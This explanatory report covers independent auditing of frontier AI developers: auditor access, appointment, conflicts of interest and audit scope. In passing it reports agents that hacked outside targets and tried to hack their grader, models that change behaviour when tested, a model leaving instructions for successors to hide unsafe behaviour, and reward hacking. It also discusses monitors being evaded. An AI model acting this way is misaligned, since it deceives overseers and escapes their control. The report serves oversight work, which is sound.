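# Independent technical auditors for frontier AI systems: access, fees and scope

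## Independent auditing of frontier AI: terms and background

In an independent audit of frontier AI, an outside body examines a developer's models, safeguards or practices and reports a judgement on them. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems, and developers are the companies that train them. The closest familiar comparison is a financial audit, in which an outside accountant reads books that shareholders never see and signs an opinion that shareholders can use. Accounting has built up professional standards and regulators over generations, while frontier AI has few auditors and very little law, and private contracts settle most of the terms one engagement at a time.

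### What a developer knows

Many important stages of a frontier model's development and use happen before outsiders have access to it. A developer trains the model over months, saves copies (checkpoints) along the way, tests them, and may use the result internally long before selling it. Some models never go on sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer may keep a dangerous system for internal use, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. Outsiders can learn little about either by testing the public product.

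The training records are private too, including the data, the behaviour that training rewarded and when staff intervened. Most incidents are also private. When California sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*; only a few had become widely known. Information about the speed of progress is partly private as well. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It based this on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and on interviews with staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

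Developers publish a good deal about their models, sometimes hundreds of pages at a time, but they choose what to report. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding this about his own company's reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A developer that wants to release a model first and sell it widely also decides whether the model is too risky to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Good faith would not fully solve this, because a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts and no developer employs experts in everything its model might do.

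Publishing everything instead of relying on auditors would release some material that helps attackers, such as the details of how safeguards work or which biological threats the developer has modelled, and some that helps competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave both reasons for the heavy redactions in METR's November report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company. Even if the raw records were published, experts would still need to interpret them.

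An independent auditor examines a developer's private material and publishes a conclusion. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the public has some reason to trust the auditor more.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment", which companies and newspapers use loosely. An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Usually that means giving the system a series of questions or scenarios and studying its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities and others for bad behaviour. Verification, which is narrower, confirms whether a specific claim, commitment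 or property is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. "Assessment" covers either or both.

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It aims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. In a *frontier AI audit*, the examiner must also be a third party and have deep, secure access to non-public information.

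Suppose a developer states that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen, and that a filter blocks such requests. Testing the model with hard biology questions is an evaluation, while checking the logs to confirm that the filter ran for every customer all year is verification. An auditor would do both, check whether the questions were hard enough and the logs complete, compare the results with a standard, and write a conclusion that states how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for expressing that confidence.

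The distinction matters because test results support only narrow conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. A model's good behaviour is also no evidence that the company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about the whole from one component examined in isolation.

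The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for something that barely exists yet, though. An audit needs a standard to audit against, and the paper says that auditing can't work without a meaningful set of safety and security standards. Many engagements in 2026 are closer to evaluation with some verification attached, whatever the parties call them (OpenAI says "assessor", Anthropic "embedded evaluator", and the White House "auditor or evaluator"). *Frontier AI Auditing* also makes a case for auditors that comes partly from people whose organizations would do the auditing, since several of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That doesn't make the definitions wrong.

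### Who counts as a third party

An internal safety team can see nearly everything and can ask colleagues questions directly. But its members depend on the company for their salaries and careers, so outsiders give less weight to what they report.

Contractors are harder to classify. Some outside experts plainly work for the developer. OpenAI, for example, has invited specialists to try a model and fill in surveys that inform its own risk assessment. But OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with third parties that tested models before release. In these agreements the tester is a "Supplier" whose work product counts as confidential information, so on paper the independent tester looked much like a contractor.

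Independent auditing is better distinguished from contract work by who decides the conclusions and who gets to hear them than by who pays, since companies also pay their financial auditors. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. By the test above it mostly is, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

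Government institutes don't need the developer's money. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which have security expertise that few private groups can match. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But CAISI did this work under a voluntary agreement, and an institute that a developer can turn away still depends on that developer for access.

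### The main auditors

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether they might escape control. Donations fund it; it takes no pay from developers but does accept free use of their models.
- Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, examines the quality and coverage of developers' own alignment tests, meaning tests of whether a model does what people intend.
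- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, evaluates what models know and can do in biology, with instruments such as its Virology Capabilities Test.
- Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic, while another part of Accenture has a deal with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses.
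- Redwood Research works on the risk of losing control of AI. One of its employees and one from METR spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026, according to METR.

### What an agreement has to settle

Because there are so few outside rules, the contract has to set the basic terms. The first is appointment, meaning who chooses the auditor and who can decline to reappoint it. The second is scope, meaning the questions, systems, period and records that the audit covers. An audit can be done very well and still be of little use if its scope covers the wrong questions.

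Access can range from using a public chatbot to examining unreleased checkpoints and source code and talking with engineers. It also includes the time allowed for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. As payment, auditors may receive money, free use of models, or nothing. Publication terms cover what auditors may say, to whom, and who must approve it first. In the agreements that OpenAI excerpted in 2025, testers had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it.

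A generous offer on one of these terms can't make up for a restrictive one on another. The public learns little from an auditor that has complete access but can't publish, or from one that can publish freely but has little access. Much therefore depends on who has more leverage in the negotiation, and at present that is the developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only legal mandates will change this.

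### From GPT-4 to the White House Accord

OpenAI says it began supporting independent evaluations of early checkpoints before launch with GPT-4, released in 2023. Open Philanthropy notes that the British and American government institutes later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By the time of GPT-5, in 2025, outside teams were testing for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer. Nearly all of these evaluations covered a single model that was being prepared for release.

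In 2026 attention shifted from models to the companies that develop them. In February and March, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. METR helped investigate, and other developers, including Anthropic, disclosed similar but milder incidents.

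The incident was one of two reasons Amodei (2026) gave on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The other was AI's growing role in building its own successors. His first proposed step was for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. A promise to slow down gives little assurance if nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic committed to the step immediately, without waiting for other developers, and within weeks named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

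Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord lists four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Under the third, each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether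 the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

That is a narrower job than Amodei's. Operating as intended presumably means as the company intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they run as designed. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency, names no auditors and sets no standards for what they must test.

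Anthropic announced its fuller programme on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, and could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of work by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord.

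thezvi argues that the engagements don't honour Altman's pledge, because they are short pilots, the auditors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the tasks is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled auditors haggling over small improvements to access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so the pledge may yet be kept, but the access announced in November falls well short of an employee's.

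Amodei has since moved towards legal requirements. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include testing and auditing requirements and embedded evaluators. The administration has so far preferred deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already have auditors, so the deadline puts more pressure on Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

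## Who appoints the auditor, and tests of independence

In the embedded engagements of 2026, the developers picked their own auditors. A government could instead let developers hire only licensed auditors, or have a public body appoint the auditor. These arrangements differ mainly in whom the auditor has to please to get its next job.

### Free choice by the developer

An auditor that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody mentions it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know, explicitly or not, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

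The best evidence that auditors feel pressure to accommodate developers comes from auditors themselves. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, redactions aside, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that a worry about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. METR, a nonprofit, took no payment from OpenAI for this work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), so the pressure doesn't come only from fees.

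A developer that is free to choose its auditors can also offer each one different terms, which is one of the complaints in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic is developing three tiers of auditors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Auditors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR, in the highest tier, does not need approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights once SecureBio finishes its current review. It is sensible for a company to get to know an auditor before sharing more secrets, but this means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will then decide whether to promote it.

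Reputation limits how far a developer can exploit its freedom to choose its auditor. A favourable report from an unknown and friendly firm would persuade few people, so a developer that wants to convince sceptics has to hire someone they respect. thezvi was scathing about the access that OpenAI offered but still called its four assessors good picks. This limit is weaker for a developer that only needs to have an auditor. The companies that promised the White House they would hire one by 31 December are in that position, because the Accord sets no qualifications for the job.

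### Licensed verifiers

The best-known proposal for narrowing the choice comes in two versions. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic published theirs in 2023 and have recently updated it. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, introduced its own in June 2025 and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, who opposes the idea, reduces it to roughly these steps:

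1. The government sets safety standards as outcomes, meaning results that a developer must achieve or avoid, and leaves the methods open.
2. The government licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet the standards.
3. A developer that opts in must obtain certification from one of the licensed organisations. In exchange it gets partial protection from certain kinds of legal liability.
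4. If a verifier fails to ensure the outcomes, the government can take away its licence.

Hadfield and Clark would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a client that falls short, but in Fathom's version, as Scholl reads it, the verifier can punish the client only by cutting off its own income from that client.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that the scheme separates technical questions from political ones, because elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and specialist verifiers determine how much there is. Competition among verifiers is supposed to improve how they measure safety. The idea has moved quickly into legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes licensed verifiers, and California's governor has signed two bills on the subject, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI.

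Scholl objects that the developer still chooses among the licensed verifiers, and will prefer one that is quick, cheap and undemanding. A verifier that asks for more than the government's minimum will lose clients, so verifiers will compete on speed and cost. He points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which also had government certification.

In some markets, customers correct this. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because they would bear the loss if it burned. Scholl doubts that AI customers would behave the same way. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, and some customers might even take a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer puts product features first.

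Scholl also doubts that the threat of losing a licence would deter verifiers. Penalties for the rating agencies came about a decade late and were never large enough to threaten the firms' survival. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms, because too few would remain. A regulator with three or four licensed AI verifiers would face the same problem if it wanted to revoke a licence. Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl notes that it would also remove the competition meant to improve methods.

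Freedman, speaking generally and not in reply to Scholl, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Both men fear this, but they disagree about whether the threat of losing a government licence would outweigh the threat of losing a client.

How well a regulator can judge verifiers by outcomes probably depends on how often the harm occurs. If the harm is frequent, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, a regulator could compare the clients of different verifiers within a year or so and remove the worst verifier. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, the clients of careless and careful verifiers have the same record until it happens, so an outcome standard gives the regulator nothing to act on before then. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for the extreme risks that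 prompt calls for frontier audits.

A regulator could avoid this problem by inspecting the verifiers' work directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. They also want standardised terms of engagement, so that a developer can't get more lenient terms by changing auditors. This seems a better answer to Scholl than the licence alone. But the overseer would have to be expert enough to recognise a weak audit, and licensing was attractive partly because government would need less of that expertise.

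### Appointment by a public body

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One major difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

If a public body appoints the auditor, the developer cannot respond to a harsh report by choosing a different auditor next time. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power of this kind. The auditors need not be civil servants, since the public body could appoint a private firm or a nonprofit.

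The auditor would then have to keep the agency happy, and agencies face pressure too. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to develop options for vetting new models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a body the companies under review had helped design would not be independent of them. Industry sources had told the New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI. Scholl, arguing against Freedman, makes the related point that the facts about vaccine safety have not kept vaccines out of politics. Public appointment protects an auditor from the developer only to the extent that the law protects the appointing body from both the developer and whoever is in office.

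### Ownership and other business

As long as developers choose their own auditors, outsiders need a way to judge those choices. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on 18 September with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings. According to Clubic, Anthropic's own conditions, published in October, bar the evaluator from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

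Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture on the same day that the letter appeared. Accenture plainly fails the condition about other business. In December 2025 the two companies had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained to use Claude. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, the finding would hurt the Claude business of its parent, Accenture. The companies did not mention the potential conflict in their press releases on the evaluation deal, according to NPR.

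In the arrangement's defence, the deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture also has many clients besides AI developers, so losing Anthropic would hardly put it out of business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents the commercial experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That may well be true, but knowing a client's business doesn't make an auditor independent. Arthur Andersen presumably knew Enron's business well, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses that case as a warning, because Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and looked away when signs of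 fraud appeared. Nobody has shown that Faculty has softened a finding, but if it reports good news about Claude, readers will have no way to rule that out.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. Refusing that much money is good evidence that Goodfire's leaders care about something else, and it means that Goodfire passes the ownership test today. But its shareholders now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and the offer could return. Selling the whole firm to a client is like an individual auditor taking a job there, and neither the letter's conditions nor Anthropic's cover such a sale. An auditing firm could address this by promising not to sell itself to a developer for some years after auditing it.

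The conflict matters less for Goodfire than it would for METR, because Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who want to know what is wrong with a training run and would have little use for flattery. If OpenAI cites the same work to the public as independent assessment, readers have more reason to ask about the $5 billion.

### Shares, jobs and friends

The letter's conditions apply to organisations, but many conflicts of interest belong to individuals. Koivula and Tlaie point out that someone who leaves a developer to become an auditor may still hold its shares, and usually can't sell them until a certain period has passed. Such an auditor would lose money if their findings lowered the company's value. The sums could be large at Anthropic, which is heading for the stock market. Shares can also bias an auditor against a competitor. For example, a former Anthropic employee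 with Anthropic shares might gain from a damning report on OpenAI. A sensible rule would therefore cover shares in any frontier developer, including those the auditor doesn't examine.

Past and prospective jobs at a developer create a similar problem. An auditor who hopes to work there soon has a reason not to make enemies, and one who recently left may be judging former colleagues or decisions they helped to make. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. To be effective, the period for former employees would have to last at least until they can sell their shares.

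Developers have also discussed restrictions on evaluators, but to stop trade secrets from leaking to rivals. In October, Reuters reported talks about preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, someone could still finish an assignment at OpenAI and start a permanent job there the following week, which a cooling-off period would prevent. If the rule applied to whole organisations, it could even weaken independence, since each auditor could work for only one developer at a time. METR's arrangement with Anthropic avoids that by keeping the embedded team's work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

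OpenAI says that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure is easy and useful, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and readers have to decide how much it matters. For example, a reader who learns that an auditor has a friend on the developer's safety team can't do much with that information.

METR has gone furthest with disclosure. Its policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports. It refuses payment from developers, as well as donations made by, or at the direction of, their employees. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage describes those donors as people who "know where the bodies are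 buried" and want more accountability. Their motive is plausible, and a conflict of interest matters less for an institute that argues for audits than for an organisation that conducts them. Still, METR's rule has the advantage that nobody needs to guess at donors' motives.

METR's personal ties are harder to deal with. It has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. NPR reported that some of the people directly involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company staff. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from the companies or their executives, but this doesn't settle the concern about personal relationships. It says its conflict-of-interest policy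 balances "required skills and potential bias", so some people with ties will work on assessments because METR needs their skills.

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI passes the financial tests fairly easily. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Transluce has published an independence policy and will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that includes questions about conflicts of interest. The agreement's term on who may join the team is more troubling.

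### The developer's veto over individuals

OpenAI must review and approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff before the pilot begins, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has this power in many of its engagements, and lists it as one reason the assessments aren't truly independent.

Some vetting of embedded auditors is reasonable, because they see unreleased models and internal records that a foreign intelligence service or a competitor would pay well for. Any company would want to know whether an auditor has leaked documents before or has a spouse at a rival firm.

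The same power can keep out the people most likely to find problems. A former employee knows which records exist and which questions staff avoid, but is also the easiest person to reject on grounds of confidentiality. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If one of them joined an auditor and asked to return to OpenAI as part of an embedded team, OpenAI could refuse on grounds that sounded reasonable, and an outsider could not tell whether it was protecting its secrets or avoiding a well-informed critic.

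It is odd to have the developer screen auditors for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to object to an auditor who owns shares in Anthropic, but much less reason to object to one who hopes for a job at OpenAI.

A veto also constrains a small auditor more than a large one. A large accounting firm can replace a rejected employee within a day, but a research nonprofit may have only one or two people who can do a particular task. The developer may never need to reject anyone, because an auditor that expects an objection to a candidate can propose someone else.

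Abuse would be harder if the developer had to give written reasons for each refusal and the auditor published the number of refusals and the grounds for them, without naming anyone. Similarly, Transluce has already promised to report which of its requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It can also take disagreements about the conditions of its work to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it can complain to someone other than the managers whose work it is assessing.

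### The small pool of experts

Few people would pass a full set of strict independence tests. Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR, among the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British systems-assurance consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

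Universities are an obvious place to look for people without such ties. Academics, government agencies and civil society groups can all act as evaluators, according to Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation. But most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the developers, according to Hatheway, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Many who stay in universities rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, so an academic with no shares or job offer may still need a developer's goodwill to do research.

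Funding is growing quickly. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. Their investment could help most with the shortage, because a large consulting firm can train people who have never worked at a developer, but those people would work for a company that sells Claude.

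For the next few years, auditors will probably have to use some people with ties to the companies being audited and limit what those people decide. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks the expertise. Under the same arrangements, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to the team how the training system works and where to look, while someone with no shares, friends or job prospects at OpenAI decides what the evidence shows and signs the report.

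## Scope: what the audit is asked to establish

After a developer and an auditor agree to work together, they have to set the scope of the audit. The scope defines the claims the auditor will test, the procedures for gathering evidence, the period the audit covers and what it excludes. The claims have to be specific enough for evidence to support or refute them, so a question like "Is this company safe?" is too broad unless the parties specify what evidence would count as a yes or a no.

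### From a worry to a claim

The clearest example is Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which starts from the worry that a capable model might secretly work against the company that trains it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) narrows this to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. OpenAI has published findings of similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

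Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement. The table paraphrases them, and its last column gives an example of a finding that would count against each.

| Claim | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave models no incentive to subvert | Training data, rewards and reasoning traces | High rewards for attempts in which the model evaded oversight |
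| Strong tests and deliberate provocation don't elicit subversion | Experiments on models and checkpoints | A test in which a model disables or evades a control |
| Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use | Evidence from internal use, including behaviour that monitors flagged | One real attempt |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Chains of thought and monitoring systems | A known attempt whose written reasoning looks innocent |

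The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model can subvert a control without leaving any readable trace of its reasoning, an auditor who searches the records and finds nothing has learned little. The first claim also needs real testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, as this training progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. This isn't subversion, but it shows that training can push a model away from its instructions.

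The middle two claims are that something doesn't happen, so a single counterexample would refute either one, but no amount of searching can prove them. The strongest conclusion an auditor can draw in the developer's favour is that it searched certain records with certain methods and found no attempt. How reassuring that is depends on how much of the record the auditor searched and whether its methods would have caught an attempt. An auditor can measure how well its methods work by planting fake attempts and counting how many the search finds.

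### The period and the exclusions

An audit describes a system at a particular time, and AI systems change quickly. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026, but they assessed it as it stood on and before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, and later told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October, so readers had independent evidence only about the earlier system.

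Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would combine three schedules: periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture; extra reviews after a major release or serious incident; and automated monitoring for things that change from day to day. A six-week pilot can only be a deep review or practice for one.

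Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and evaluation periods, according to UA.News. A model outside the agreed set could therefore behave badly throughout the pilot without contradicting Apollo's reports. The two reports will, however, list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

### Who writes the claims

If an audit starts from the developer's claims, there may be none worth checking. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature given the state of the science. In her view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Even good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may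 simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming their own hypotheses about the risks and finding creative ways to test them. OpenAI's earlier practice was closer to this in form. In 2025 it described its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which each team used its own methods to reach its own claim about a particular capability.

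Both approaches have drawbacks. When an audit tests a stated claim, readers can tell whether the developer passed, but whoever drafts the claims also decides what goes unexamined. An open-ended investigation can find something that no claim covers, but if it finds nothing, readers can't easily interpret that result or compare one developer with another. Brundage and colleagues favour a standard process in which auditors still choose their methods, define their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge. METR's pilot at OpenAI is a small version of that compromise. The two organisations have agreed which training run METR will examine, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

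### What an auditor can examine

Audits most often examine a single model. METR has published reports on individual models since March 2023, when it evaluated GPT-4 and Claude, and by September 2026 its list included Claude Opus 5.5. These reports mainly concern what a model can do on its own. An auditor can also examine the training run that produced the model. The LessWrong post *we need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that developers study training mostly to fix problems with capability and usability. They have little commercial reason to look for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) if it is hard to see in the finished product. Even if a developer looked carefully and found nothing, outsiders would have no particular reason to believe it.

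An audit of a safeguard tests whether the safeguard works. METR and Redwood did this for OpenAI's monitoring. The result always depends on which models the safeguard is tested against. A monitor that catches this year's agents may miss next year's, so auditors should state which models a pass applies to.

A developer's risk report takes less work to audit, since the auditor may need only the document. In an October assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one section of Anthropic's August report. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the document can catch a weak inference or a danger that the developer forgot. But if the report is wrong that a monitor covers all internal traffic, the reviewer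 has no way to find out.

In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, the document in which a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Suppose a company has promised in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability before staff use it internally, and to have a named executive approve the result. The auditor would list the models that staff used that year, find the date each was first used, and compare it with the dates of the test and the approval. This takes little AI expertise, but the auditor needs a complete list of models, which outsiders don't have. The rule must also be specific enough for the auditor to tell whether the company broke it, unlike a promise to test "as appropriate".

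Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a developer's practices with applicable regulations and industry best practice, as well as with the developer's own policies, so that a developer with a weak framework doesn't pass easily. This makes the review harder and more contentious, because auditors have to decide what best practice is while companies are still developing it.

The broadest audits cover the whole organisation. METR describes its *Frontier Risk Report* as based on entities rather than models, and intends to repeat it periodically instead of waiting for public releases. Each of the four participating companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. This approach catches things that audits tied to releases would miss, such as a powerful model that the company never sells.

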